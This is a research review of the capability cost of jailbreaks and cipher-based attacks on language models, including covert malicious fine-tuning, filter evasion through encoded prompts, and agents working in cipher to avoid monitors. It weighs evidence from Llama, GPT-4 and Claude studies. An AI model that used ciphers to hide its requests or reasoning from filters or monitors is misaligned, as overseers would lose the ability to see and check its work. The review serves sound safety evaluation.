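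The capability loss from encoding answers has been studied least. Fang and colleagues and Li and colleagues let models reply in ordinary text, while Halawi and colleagues encoded the questions and answers together. To isolate this loss, researchers would have to ask questions in English and compare a model's answers in cipher with its answers in English.

The split-word experiments give an indirect hint about how answering in cipher affects accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B kept about 83% of its usual performance on questions with written answers and 77% on multiple-choice questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that written answers help because the model writes in normal tokens and can draw on that text as it continues. A model that has to answer in cipher lacks this help, since its own text is also in fragments. If their suggestion is right, writing in cipher lowers accuracy beyond the loss from reading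 it, and this extra loss should be larger on harder questions that need more working. This is conjecture, because they did not test encoded answers.

### Codebreaking in 2026

Models have become far better at breaking codes since Li and colleagues ran their tests. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took six hours to decipher a wartime letter from 1809 that had gone unsolved for more than 200 years. The same model broke a message from Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of how the model chose a promising message, guessed that a place name appeared twice in it, and wrote software to search for the key.

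Models can also break some modern encryption schemes, mostly ones with known weaknesses. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave five leading models the source code of 49 schemes that experts already knew how to break in practice. The weakest model broke 32 and the strongest 42. Another 142 schemes had no known practical break, and each model broke only 6 to 12 of these at full strength. Some models also found flaws that, as far as the researchers know, nobody had reported before.

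These results show that the *CipherBank* scores are a poor guide to what current models can decrypt, but they are much weaker evidence of how much capability a model loses by working in cipher. GPT-6 Astra attacked Enigma with programs, and the models in *CryptanalysisBench* had to submit working attack scripts. All of these models could plan in ordinary language and leave the letter-by-letter work to a computer. A model that must read and write entirely in cipher can do neither, unless it has tools and whoever is monitoring it fails to notice the decoded text.

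*Trojan-Speak* (2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, gives more direct evidence that the loss of capability can be small. It reports under 5% degradation from encoded fine-tuning in models with at least 14 billion parameters, compared with more than 25% in earlier work.

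## The jailbreak tax study of 2025: separating lost refusals from lost ability

A model that an attacker has fine-tuned in cipher may get fewer questions right because it has lost its refusals or because it has to work in cipher. If losing the refusals is the cause, accuracy would fall even when the attacker works in plain English. If the cipher is the cause, the drop should shrink as models get better at reading and writing in cipher.

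Nikolić and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and the University of Pennsylvania, measured how jailbreaks that don't use a cipher affect a model's accuracy once they defeat its refusals. They tested eight jailbreaks, including fine-tuning in plain English, and presented the results at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy only slightly, while a method that rewrites the request reduced it by up to 92%.

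### Refusing harmless questions

To measure the lost ability, the researchers needed questions with known answers and a version of each model that would answer them without refusing. Harmful requests provide neither, so the researchers chose questions that the models already answered. They recorded the accuracy of the answers, made the models refuse the same questions, and then used jailbreaks to undo the refusals.

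The jailbreak tax study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a biosecurity test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and 1,000 grade-school math word problems from GSM8K. Some experiments also used MATH, a set of competition problems at five levels of difficulty.

Nikolić and colleagues made Llama 3.1 models refuse questions on the subject either by giving them a standing instruction not to answer or by fine-tuning them on examples of refusals. With the instruction, Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the grade-school problems, but the 8B model refused only 69.5%. Fine-tuning made both refuse about 95%.

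Training the models to refuse might have made them less able, in which case no jailbreak could have restored their original accuracy. To check, the researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on subjects it still answered, and its accuracy changed too little to matter. After fine-tuning to refuse mathematics, it scored 84.6% on questions in the humanities and social sciences, compared with 83.6% before. After fine-tuning to refuse biology, it scored 87.0% on the easiest competition problems, compared with 88.5% before.

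Refusals of this kind are artificial, so the researchers also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with its existing safety training. They had GPT-4o reword grade-school math problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, keeping the numbers and answers the same. Claude refused 92.8% of the reworded problems.

Rewording a problem can make it harder or garble it, so the researchers also made a version of each problem about harmless, odd subjects such as unicorns and magic potions. They kept the sinister version only if the model had solved the harmless one. The precaution was necessary because Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the ordinary grade-school problems but only 52.0% of the unicorn problems.

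### Counting only answered questions

The formula for the jailbreak tax has the same form as relative degradation:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ baseline accuracy

The jailbreak tax compares the original model's accuracy, measured before it was made to refuse, with the jailbroken model's accuracy on only the questions it answers. Leaving out refusals keeps a jailbreak that often fails to get an answer from looking like one that damages the model's ability. One jailbreak, which fills the prompt with examples of answered questions, got Llama 3.1 70B to answer fewer than 20% of the biology questions. Suppose the model answered 180 out of 1,000 and got 142 right. Its accuracy would be 79%, about the same as the original model's 79.2%, so the tax would be close to zero. Counting the refusals as wrong answers would reduce its accuracy to 14% and raise the tax to 82%,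 even though the model had lost no ability.

The distinction also matters to an attacker, who can recognize a refusal and try again but may not notice a wrong answer.

The formula is less reliable when a model still refuses most questions. The questions it answers may be easier than the rest, which would hide some of the loss of ability. With only 180 answers, chance could also move the score by about six points in either direction. Both problems matter less when a jailbreak gets the model to answer most questions.

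(The paper's definition of success is a little muddled. In the text, a jailbreak succeeds when the model gives the correct answer in the required format, but in the equations any answer counts. The equations must be right, because otherwise jailbroken accuracy would always be 100%.)

### What the jailbreaks cost

For Llama 3.1 70B, overriding the instruction to refuse restored the original accuracy in both biology and mathematics, which showed that the model had not lost the ability. Fine-tuning the model on ordinary questions and correct answers also largely preserved its accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues show the fine-tuning result only in charts, but Zhu and colleagues later described the tax as near zero.

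The largest loss came from PAIR, a method in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers it. Llama 3.1 70B lost about 92% of its accuracy on grade-school mathematics under PAIR (the paper's abstract gives 92% and its results section 91%). The original model solved 93.9% of these problems, so the jailbroken model solved about 8% of those it answered.

The wrong answers could look convincing. One problem asked how much more cargo one worker had earned than another after 20 shipments, and the correct answer was 20 kilograms. After a jailbreak, the model wrote a detailed solution to the drug-trafficking version, but it needlessly split the shipments across different pay rates and got 7 kilograms.

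The jailbreak tax can't go as high on the biology questions, because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy. For Llama 3.1 70B, it could hardly exceed 68%.

On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the loss reached 26%. Two of the jailbreaks got Claude to answer more than 99% of the problems, so they would have seemed to work almost perfectly if only refusals had been counted. The Llama results had the same pattern. Jailbreaks with similar answer rates could have very different taxes, and Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between answer rate and tax.

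The jailbreak tax was not lower for larger models. Nikolić and colleagues repeated the tests with the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, and most jailbreaks still reduced ability by about as much. Results on Claude models in 2026 suggest the opposite, and in the cipher experiments the larger Llama model lost much less ability than the smaller one.

The two sets of results may be compatible, because rewriting and enciphering damage a request in different ways. Rewriting may remove a detail the model needs or add a story that distracts it. A larger model can't recover a missing detail, but a cipher preserves every letter, so a model that reads the cipher better can recover the whole question. Missing details can't be the full explanation, though, since some rewriting methods reduced performance even when the researchers told the rewriting model to leave the question unchanged.

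Harder problems did not consistently raise the tax either. The original Llama 3.1 70B solved 44.5% of the hardest competition problems, and PAIR removed more than 80% of that accuracy, but PAIR's tax was even higher on grade-school problems. This is some evidence that jailbreaks don't always reduce accuracy more on harder questions, although the jailbreaks tested work quite differently from a cipher.

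The jailbreak in the study most like a cipher translates the request into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili. With it, the model lost more than 40% of its accuracy on the hardest competition problems. That fits the idea that a model loses ability when it works in a form of text it was trained on less. But translation can also introduce mistakes into a problem, which correct encipherment does not.

### Why the cipher probably causes most of the loss

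Plain fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals with little loss of ability. Covert malicious fine-tuning also undoes them, but it leaves the model much less accurate than the original. The main thing it adds is a cipher, which the model has to learn and then use for both the question and the answer, so the cipher should account for most of the loss.

Llama 3.1 70B provides the closest comparison because different teams attacked it in plain English and in cipher. Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned it in plain English and largely preserved its accuracy. When Youstra and colleagues tested it in cipher, it lost 34 points on school science questions. The teams used different questions and training data, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such a large loss.

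The GPT-4 results support the same conclusion. About three quarters of the loss that Halawi and colleagues measured appeared before the harmful training, when the model still refused most harmful requests. Removing refusals could therefore explain at most about a quarter of the loss, and probably explains less.

This still doesn't show whether the earlier loss came from using the cipher or from the training needed to learn it. The table shows which scores on the school science test would distinguish between the two causes.

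| Version of GPT-4 | Score in English | Score in cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.4% | None |
| After learning the cipher | None | 80.5% |
| After learning the cipher and the harmful stage | None | 75.3% |
| After the same harmful examples in plain English | None | None |

The most useful missing score is the English one in the third row. If the finished attack model still scored about 96% in English, nearly all of its 21-point loss would come from having to use the cipher. If it scored about 75%, the fine-tuning would have damaged the model generally, and the cipher would have added almost nothing. The result from Nikolić and colleagues is a reason to expect a score much closer to 96%, but it isn't proof, because learning a cipher takes the model much further from ordinary text than learning to answer biology questions does, and could overwrite more of what it knows.

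### How cheap plain fine-tuning really is

The argument depends heavily on plain fine-tuning causing little loss of ability, and Nikolić and colleagues tested a rather favourable case. They removed the refusals by training the model on correct answers in the same subject it had refused. This training could improve the model's accuracy in the subject and so hide some damage. An attacker who trains a model on harmful answers cannot be sure they are correct.

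The refusals were also artificial in every fine-tuning test. Claude was the only model whose original safety training the study attacked, and the study did not fine-tune Claude.

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned commercial models that had real safety training to make them comply with harmful requests. They then tested four OpenAI models on 570 questions from MMLU, a 57-subject test. Three scored about as well as before, but GPT-4.1 mini lost accuracy with every type of fine-tuning they tried.

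Removing refusals without any training also seems to reduce a model's ability only slightly. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes an edit to the internal workings of Llama 3.3 70B that suppresses refusals. It reports an average answer-quality score of 0.81 for the edited model, against 0.87 for the unedited one.

Fine-tuning may harm written answers more than it harms multiple-choice scores. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), suppressing refusals with an edit of this kind preserved the quality of answers to harmless open-ended questions better than fine-tuning did. One likely reason comes from *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models will try to persuade people on harmful topics. It warns that fine-tuning of this sort can dramatically change the style and quality of a model's replies, because the model also picks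 up other characteristics of its training examples.

This could explain some of the vague answers that GPT-4 gave in cipher. The harmful examples Halawi and colleagues used came from an older, weaker model, and GPT-4 may have learned to write like it. If so, the same training in English would have made the answers just as vague.

Models that reason at length before answering can lose ability in another way. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-14B rapidly stopped producing valid reasoning when fine-tuned on examples that left the reasoning out, even though its accuracy improved on chemistry questions, the subject of the training. The Llama models that Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned have no separate reasoning stage to lose. In newer models, a cipher attack that trains on short answers could cause damage unrelated to the cipher, and a test on familiar questions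 might not reveal it.

The argument still holds for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, whose losses in cipher were large. Even if plain fine-tuning had reduced GPT-4's accuracy by as much as 5%, that would be less than a quarter of the 22% it lost in the full attack. The argument is weaker when the total loss is small, because ordinary damage from fine-tuning could account for all of a 5% loss in cipher.

### The missing experiment

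To test this directly, researchers would train some copies of a model on harmful examples in plain English and other copies on the same examples in cipher, then ask all of them the same harmless questions. They would also need a copy that had learned the cipher but received its harmful training in English, to separate the effect of learning the cipher from the effect of harmful training in it. No published experiment appears to have done this, though several come close.

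Murphy and colleagues came closest. They fine-tuned models on harmful examples, some with answers in ordinary English and others with answers in a cipher or in a language with little text online, such as Zulu. An automated grader then scored the fine-tuned models' answers for willingness and quality.

In most cases, a model that refused less also scored higher. Ciphers and rare languages were the exception, with many scores much lower than the refusal rates would suggest. Murphy and colleagues think that working in these forms probably made the answers worse. They expect this effect to shrink as models get better at them, which is what should happen if the cipher or language itself causes the loss.

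The comparison falls short of a direct test in three ways. The requests were in English, so the models only had to write in the cipher, not read it. The models had no separate stage of harmless training to learn the cipher. The grader judged whether an answer was specific and convincing, but not whether it was correct.

The MMLU test could have supplied the missing figures on how much the cipher reduced accuracy, but Murphy and colleagues left the cipher out of it. This was sensible because the models applied the cipher inconsistently. The cipher moved each letter by one place, so a correct B could look like a C, and a wrong answer could look right.

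Murphy and colleagues also compared one of their English-language attacks on GPT-4 with the two encoded attacks by Halawi and colleagues, using the same harmful requests. The model attacked in English scored significantly higher than both encoded versions. The encoded versions had complied with nearly all the requests by the original count, so lower answer quality is a likelier cause of the gap than refusals. But the attacks differed in more than the encoding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoding's effect.

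In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues kept the harmful training similar and varied the cipher. Llama 3.1 70B could not use two of the ciphers, so the study is good evidence that a cipher alone can destroy a model's usefulness. But the experiment had no version trained in plain English, so it doesn't show how much of the loss with an easier cipher comes from the cipher itself.

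*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a replication with four ciphers. As a control, the researchers trained some models on the encoded harmful examples without first teaching them the cipher, so the examples should have meant nothing to them. They also repeated the training four times for each cipher and model, which Halawi and colleagues did not report doing. The researchers in the replication compared the models by counting harmful responses. Testing the same models on harmless questions in English and in cipher would show how much each stage of training reduces accuracy, and how much that reduction varies between training runs.

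## Claude models in 2026: encoded questions and stronger models

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced the ability of bigger Llama models about as much as that of smaller ones. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic got a different result with Claude models. They tested five models with 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use a cipher. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the strongest, Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%.

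These figures mostly measure how much performance models lose when a question is encoded, not how much they lose after covert malicious fine-tuning. They could be too high or too low as estimates for a fine-tuned model. The tested models saw the ciphers only in prompts, and this lack of training should make their losses larger than a fine-tuned model's. But they could often reason in English before answering, which should make their losses smaller.

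### Ten ways of asking

Most of the jailbreaks came from people experienced in attacking deployed safeguards, either outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme or expert testers at the British and American government AI institutes. The rest came from published research.

Zhu and colleagues applied the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five tests. One of them, GPQA Diamond, contains 198 graduate-level science questions. The other four cover biology: the WMDP biosecurity questions that Nikolić and colleagues also used, a virology test called VCT, and two tests of laboratory work called ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios.

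The researchers tested the models on each set of questions with ten prompt wordings. In some they asked for an immediate answer, and in others they asked for an explanation, a self-check or a full decoding first. For each jailbreak they kept only the best of the ten scores, because a determined attacker would also look for the wording that worked best. They ran Opus 4.6 both with and without extended thinking, bringing the total to six model settings and 840 combinations of setting, test and jailbreak. No single wording was best in more than 20.2% of these combinations.

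Using the best-scoring prompt wording is a sensible way to avoid underestimating an attacker, but chance can inflate the scores because the researchers picked the wording using the same questions they scored. They did the same for the plain-text scores, which should cancel much of the bias. Oddly, with extended thinking, Opus 4.6 got its best plain-text score on two of the five tests when the prompt told it to decode the question first, although there was nothing to decode. Restating the question may have helped, or the result may have been chance.

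The ProtocolQA results also hint at how noisy the scores are. With extended thinking, Opus 4.6 scored 66.7% in plain text and averaged 66.7% across the 28 jailbreaks, so unless every jailbreak scored the same, some scored higher than plain text. Differences of a few points on the smaller tests are weak evidence of a change in capability.

### The trend across models

The table gives relative degradation, calculated from the average accuracies in the paper. Each figure averages all 28 jailbreaks, including the nine that use no cipher. The tests are in order of how much reasoning they need, by the researchers' measure, from least to most.

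| Model | WMDP biology | ProtocolQA | VCT | CloningScenarios | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33.0% | 30.2% | 31.7% | 31.1% | 39.5% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 13.7% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 29.7% | 26.8% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0% | 11.3% | 20.7% | 27.4% | 23.7% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.9% | 5.8% | 11.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 4.4% | 11.9% | 17.3% | 17.5% | 11.4% |
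| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 2.3% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 24.5% | 5.5% | 7.7% |

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 64.6% in plain text to 39.1% under the jailbreaks, a loss of 25.5 points, or 39.5% of its plain-text accuracy. After correcting for guessing on these four-option questions, the loss is 64%.

Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking fell 5.1 points on the same questions, from 92.4% to 87.3%. This is a relative decline of 5.5%, or about 8% after correcting for guessing. The correction therefore makes the contrast between the two models larger. Even so, Opus's share of wrong answers rose by two thirds, from 7.6% to 12.7%.

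CloningScenarios is the big exception. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored 97.0% in plain text and 73.2% under the jailbreaks, a loss of 24.5%, not much smaller than Haiku's. Zhu and colleagues explain that plain-text performance on this test rose faster than jailbroken performance. Extended thinking raised Opus 4.6's plain-text score by 21.2 points but its jailbroken score by only 10.5.

This one test accounts for nearly two thirds of the 7.7% average loss. Without it, the average would be 3.5%. The test also seems to be very small, because the plain-text scores all fit a test of 33 questions. On a test that size, each question is worth about three points, and 97.0% means 32 right.

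Part of the loss on CloningScenarios may come from a limit on reply length. The researchers capped replies at 16,384 tokens, and the median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to a prompt in this test. A model that wrote out a long decoding and then worked through the problem could have reached the cap before it finished. This is conjecture, but it would explain why a model that does so well on the other four tests does badly on this one.

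### Extended thinking

Opus 4.6 without extended thinking did only slightly better than Opus 4.5, with an average loss of 11.4% compared with 11.8%. Most of the remaining improvement came from extended thinking, which cut Opus 4.6's average loss from 9.9% to 3.5% when CloningScenarios is excluded.

The 7.7% figure is harder to apply to a cipher attack that has to stay hidden, because the model presumably did its extra thinking in ordinary language, where a company that reads the thinking could see what the question was about. An attacker could try to make the model think in cipher instead, but Guo, Sleight and Roger found that models reason poorly in cipher, so the attacker might lose the benefit that extended thinking gave in this study. For an attacker who must hide everything, the 11.4% figure is probably a better starting point, though it still comes from a model that could write out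 its working in English.

A strong model with a moderate loss of ability can still be more useful to an attacker than a weaker model with no loss, because the attacker cares more about how good the answers are than about what share of ability the model has lost. Under the jailbreaks, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored higher on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did in plain text. It also beat the plain-text score of Opus 4.5 on GPQA Diamond and came within five points of it on the other four.

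### What the ciphers cost

The averages understate the loss from ciphers, at least for the better models. Zhu and colleagues plot eight representative jailbreaks, four with ciphers and four without. The losses from the four without ciphers drop sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stay in single digits. The cipher losses are larger on the weaker models and shrink more gradually.

The paper gives no average for the 19 ciphers alone, but the average performance loss across all 28 jailbreaks, 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, limits what it could be. If the other nine jailbreaks caused no loss, the cipher average would be 7.7 × 28 ÷ 19, or about 11%. If they caused some loss, it would be lower, so the cipher average is probably between 8% and 11%.

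Even an average over ciphers alone would combine very different losses. When the researchers sorted each model's jailbreaks from least to most damaging, the losses stayed near zero for a while and then rose steeply. The rise began later for better models. Some ciphers barely reduced the stronger models' performance, while a handful remained difficult for every model. The average therefore depends heavily on how many easy and hard ciphers are in the collection. The trend across models is more trustworthy than the size of any average, because the researchers tested every model on the same jailbreaks.

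The easy ciphers were also of little use against Anthropic's own filter. Zhu and colleagues tested it with 25 harmful biology prompts on three of the models. The complex ciphers that often evaded the filter reduced the models' capability by roughly a third, and the filter stopped nearly everything simpler. For this filter, then, a third is a more realistic estimate of the capability lost by hiding a request in a prompted cipher than 7.7% or 11%.

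One of the strongest attacks in the study, however, uses no cipher and leaves the question itself unaltered, and it reduced the performance of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking by only 2%. The versions of that attack that best evaded the filter reduced performance no more than the others did. This suggests that decoding causes the loss and that evading a filter does not in itself reduce performance.

### Decoding the question

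A model has to decode an encoded question before it can answer it. Zhu and colleagues examined GPQA Diamond transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to see how often decoding failed. Decoding success was closely correlated with task success (0.793). Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean they have no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that a linear fit to the other explains, which is about 63% here. Decoding therefore seems to matter a lot, but more than a third of the variation remains unexplained.

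The correlation may exaggerate the effect of decoding. Opus 4.5 is better than Haiku 4.5 at decoding, but it is also better at science and would get more of these questions right in plain English. Pooling the two models would produce some correlation even if decoding made no difference. Comparing one model's accuracy on questions it decoded correctly with its accuracy on questions it garbled would be a better test, especially if the researchers also controlled for each question's difficulty in English.

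Other results in the paper do suggest the same thing. The wording that most often worked best for Haiku 4.5 asked for an answer straight away. For Opus 4.5, and for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the best wording was most often the one that asked for a full decoding first. Asking for a careful decoding only helps a model that can do it. Haiku also lost a similar share of its accuracy on every test, however much reasoning the test needed, as you would expect if it often failed at decoding, before it reached the science.

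### Reasoning and recall

A model that has decoded the question can still fail to answer it. To see whether this happens more on questions that need reasoning, Zhu and colleagues first measured how much reasoning each test requires. They compared the models' best plain-text scores with the scores the models got when they had to answer immediately, and called the difference the reasoning gap. It averaged 1 point on WMDP biology, 7 on ProtocolQA and VCT, 17 on CloningScenarios and 25 on GPQA Diamond.

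Across all six model settings, jailbreaks lowered scores by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP biology. In three of the settings (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 without extended thinking), ranking the tests by loss gives nearly the same order as ranking them by reasoning gap.

The researchers express the match as a rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists and ignores the size of the differences. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For five tests:

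rank correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank ÷ 20)

The three settings each have a rank correlation of 0.90 because two neighbouring tests have swapped places and the rest are in order. Each swapped test is one place off, so the correlation is 1 − 2 ÷ 20. With Opus 4.5, for example, ProtocolQA has a slightly smaller loss than WMDP biology, although it needs more reasoning. The correlation is 0.60 for Sonnet 4 and 0.30 for Haiku 4.5.

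This is weak evidence because there are only five tests. Five tests can be ranked in 120 orders, and five of those orders would score 0.90 or more, so chance alone would produce such a match about 4% of the time. The three models' identical scores are not independent evidence, since all three models took the same five tests. The tests also differ in subject, length and answer format, and any of these could produce the same order. Zhu and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive.

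The link between reasoning demand and capability loss is also weaker for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the strongest setting, where the same calculation gives a rank correlation of only 0.60. GPQA Diamond needs the most reasoning, but the loss there fell to 5.5%, below the loss on VCT, so greater reasoning demand does not always make a jailbreak more damaging. Extended thinking may have given the model enough room both to decode the question and to reason about it.

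Zhu and colleagues suggest that decoding and reasoning compete for the same limited capacity, and that small errors then build up over several steps. They did not test this directly, but their preliminary experiment with agents found much larger losses, which is consistent with the idea.

Nikolić and colleagues saw no clear rise in the jailbreak tax as mathematics problems got harder, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Zhu and colleagues' results. Even the easiest problems Nikolić and colleagues used needed several steps of working, so they were comparing one reasoning test with another, while Zhu and colleagues were mostly comparing reasoning with recall. The loss could be larger for reasoning than for recall without rising further as the reasoning gets harder.

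### Long prompts and strange ones

Jailbreaks that make the prompt much longer tend to reduce performance more. Across all 28 jailbreaks, Zhu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the number of tokens a jailbreak added and the average performance loss. The correlation was strongest on GPQA Diamond, at 0.85, and weakest on CloningScenarios, at 0.41, where nearly all the encoded prompts were already very long.

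This result is more reliable than the one about reasoning because it rests on 28 jailbreaks instead of five tests. For the 19 ciphers alone, the correlation was 0.59. With so few ciphers, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.8, but it is unlikely to be zero.

This fits what other experiments found about splitting words into fragments. But prompts also get longer when an attacker adds elaborate instructions or combines several tricks, so the correlation doesn't show that the extra tokens cause the damage. To test that, researchers would have to lengthen a prompt without making it harder to decode.

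Zhu and colleagues found no significant relationship between the loss and the text's perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts each successive token poorly. The rank correlation was −0.25, and after they allowed for length it was 0.13, which is well within what chance would produce. Some of the longest codes repeat a small set of symbols, so their text is fairly predictable even though it takes a lot of work to decode.

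This can be reconciled with the finding by McCoy and colleagues that GPT-4 could undo common letter shifts but not rare ones. Perplexity measures how predictable the encoded text is, while McCoy and colleagues varied how often people use the code. A two-place shift and a 13-place shift both produce gibberish, and their perplexity could be similar even if a model has seen one code thousands of times and the other hardly ever. A model's familiarity with a code could therefore still matter a great deal.

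### Why the Llama results differ

The two studies differ most clearly in their attacks. Nikolić and colleagues used no ciphers, and their rewriting methods may have removed details that no model could recover. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and encodings, which keep the question intact.

The studies also used different models, and the Llama models may have been too weak to show the improvement. On the WMDP biology questions, the three Llama models scored 69.5%, 79.2% and 82.8% in plain text. Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model in the later study, scored 82.2%. The largest Llama was therefore about level with the smallest Claude, though the comparison is rough because the teams used different prompts. Much of the Claude models' improvement on this test came between Haiku 4.5 and the next model up, Sonnet 4, with the loss falling from 33.0% to 13.7%.

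That can't be the whole explanation, because Youstra and colleagues found a large improvement between the 8B and 70B Llama models when the attack used a cipher. Nikolić and colleagues tested the same two sizes and found no such improvement with most of their jailbreaks. The type of attack therefore seems to explain more than model strength does.

Scoring may account for some of the rest, because only Zhu and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. If Haiku 4.5 refused more of the suspicious-looking prompts than Opus 4.6 did, part of the apparent improvement would come from fewer refusals rather than greater ability. Publishing the refusals separately would show whether this happened. Zhu and colleagues also gave each jailbreak ten chances to do well, which probably helped the stronger models more, since they were better at following instructions to decode first.

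The evidence that better models lose less capability is fairly good for ciphers, because the pattern appears in both Llama and Claude. It is much less clear for jailbreaks that rewrite a request. Zhu and colleagues expect their trend to hold for other companies' models, but they tested only Claude.

### Prompted ciphers and trained ones

Training can greatly reduce the capability loss. *Trojan-Speak* reports that Haiku 4.5 kept 95% to 97% of its accuracy on three tests after fine-tuning in an encoding, whereas the same model lost a third under the prompted jailbreaks. The comparison is a little unfair, because the model had practised the one encoding thoroughly but had not trained on the jailbreaks, which were a mixed collection. Still, predictions of the loss after fine-tuning could be far too high if they are based on the prompted results, particularly for a small model.

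Losses were larger under two attacks that disguised the answer as well as the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, relative losses of 34% and 56%. Sonnet 4, from the same generation, lost an average of 26.8% on that test across 28 jailbreaks in the study by Zhu and colleagues. Two attacks are too few to show how much of the difference comes from disguising the answers, especially since many of the 28 jailbreaks were mild.

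### Models released since

Opus 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's best model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, describes gains over Opus 4.8 in mathematical and scientific reasoning and places Claude Fable 5 above Opus 5 overall. No one appears to have published a comparable test of encoded questions on these models. If the trend has continued, they should lose less than Opus 4.6 did, but its loss was already close to zero on some tests, so harder questions would be more informative.

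More recently, Fluri and colleagues also tested several Claude models at codebreaking, using their 49 breakable encryption schemes. Haiku 4.5 broke none and Sonnet 4.5 broke nine, while Opus 4.6 broke 30, Opus 4.8 broke 36 and Sonnet 5 broke 37. The jump from Haiku to Opus resembles the pattern in the jailbreak study, and later models improved more slowly. But the models broke these schemes by writing attack programs, so the results are only weak evidence for the trend.

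A simpler test suggests that models in general cannot yet read codes reliably. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on everyday tasks, without tools, in the second half of August. Ten of the tasks gave the model a rule and a single encoded word to decode. Average accuracy on these was only about 50% to 60%, but that average includes small and old models as well as leading ones, and ten words is a very small sample. Single words are also harder than sentences in one way, because they give the model no context for correcting a mistake.

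## Agents working in cipher: the cost over long tasks

To stay hidden over a long task, an agent has to write its plans, notes and instructions in cipher as well as its answer. Zhu and colleagues tried this in a small preliminary experiment with nine jailbreaks, five of which used ciphers. The agents' scores fell by an average of 40.0%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on single questions.

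The agents kept slipping into plain English, so the 40% loss doesn't measure the effect of working in cipher throughout. The figure also includes losses from the four jailbreaks that don't use ciphers.

### Biology tasks under nine jailbreaks

The tasks came from an internal benchmark of open-ended biology research. Each task required an agent to use tools such as web search, delegate parts of the work to subagents (other agents that it starts) and combine the results into a final answer. The researchers used a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals, so refusals should not explain the lower scores. They gave it 30 tasks under each jailbreak and decoded its answers before grading them.

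The agent scored 58.6% in plain text. ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places, lowered the score by one point, a relative drop of 1.7%. Morse code lowered it to about 23%, a relative drop of 60.7%. The stronger Claude models had effectively solved Morse on single questions, so a model that can decode a message evidently may not be able to work in that code.

The difference between ROT13 and Morse might be due to length, since both codes are common and familiarity alone can't explain it. ROT13 replaces each letter with one other letter, while Morse uses up to four symbols per letter, so an agent working in Morse has far more to write and more chances to make mistakes. This is conjecture, because the researchers did not test why the two codes differed.

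With 30 tasks, chance could move a score by up to 18 points in either direction, though probably less if the tasks gave partial credit. The Morse result is too large to be due to chance, but the ROT13 result is compatible with anything from no loss to a fairly serious one.

The worst loss, 75.6%, came from a jailbreak that does not use a cipher. An attack that had barely affected answers to single questions also did much more damage on agent tasks. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the attack's added text overriding the task instructions, and they expect that an attacker would adapt it to agents. Part of the 40% average loss therefore seems to come from using jailbreaks on tasks they were not designed for.

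The researchers don't give a separate average for the five ciphers. Every jailbreak except ROT13 reduced capability by at least 10%, so, based on the reported figures, the average reduction across the ciphers could be anywhere from about 18% to 51%.

### Slips into plain text

A second language model checked whether each of the agent's turns was in cipher, ignoring web searches and the markup around tool calls. The share of turns in cipher ranged from 27.5% to 76.5%, depending on the cipher. Even with the cipher they followed most, agents wrote nearly a quarter of their turns in plain text, where a monitor could have caught them. Web searches also had to be in plain text.

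The plain-text turns probably made the tasks easier, so agents that stayed in cipher throughout would probably have lost more ability. But these agents had seen the ciphers only in their prompts, and fine-tuning in one cipher could reduce the loss, as it did for Haiku 4.5 on ordinary tests in *Trojan-Speak*. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that a more sophisticated attacker might preserve more of the agent's ability. The loss for a fine-tuned agent could therefore be well above or well below 40%.

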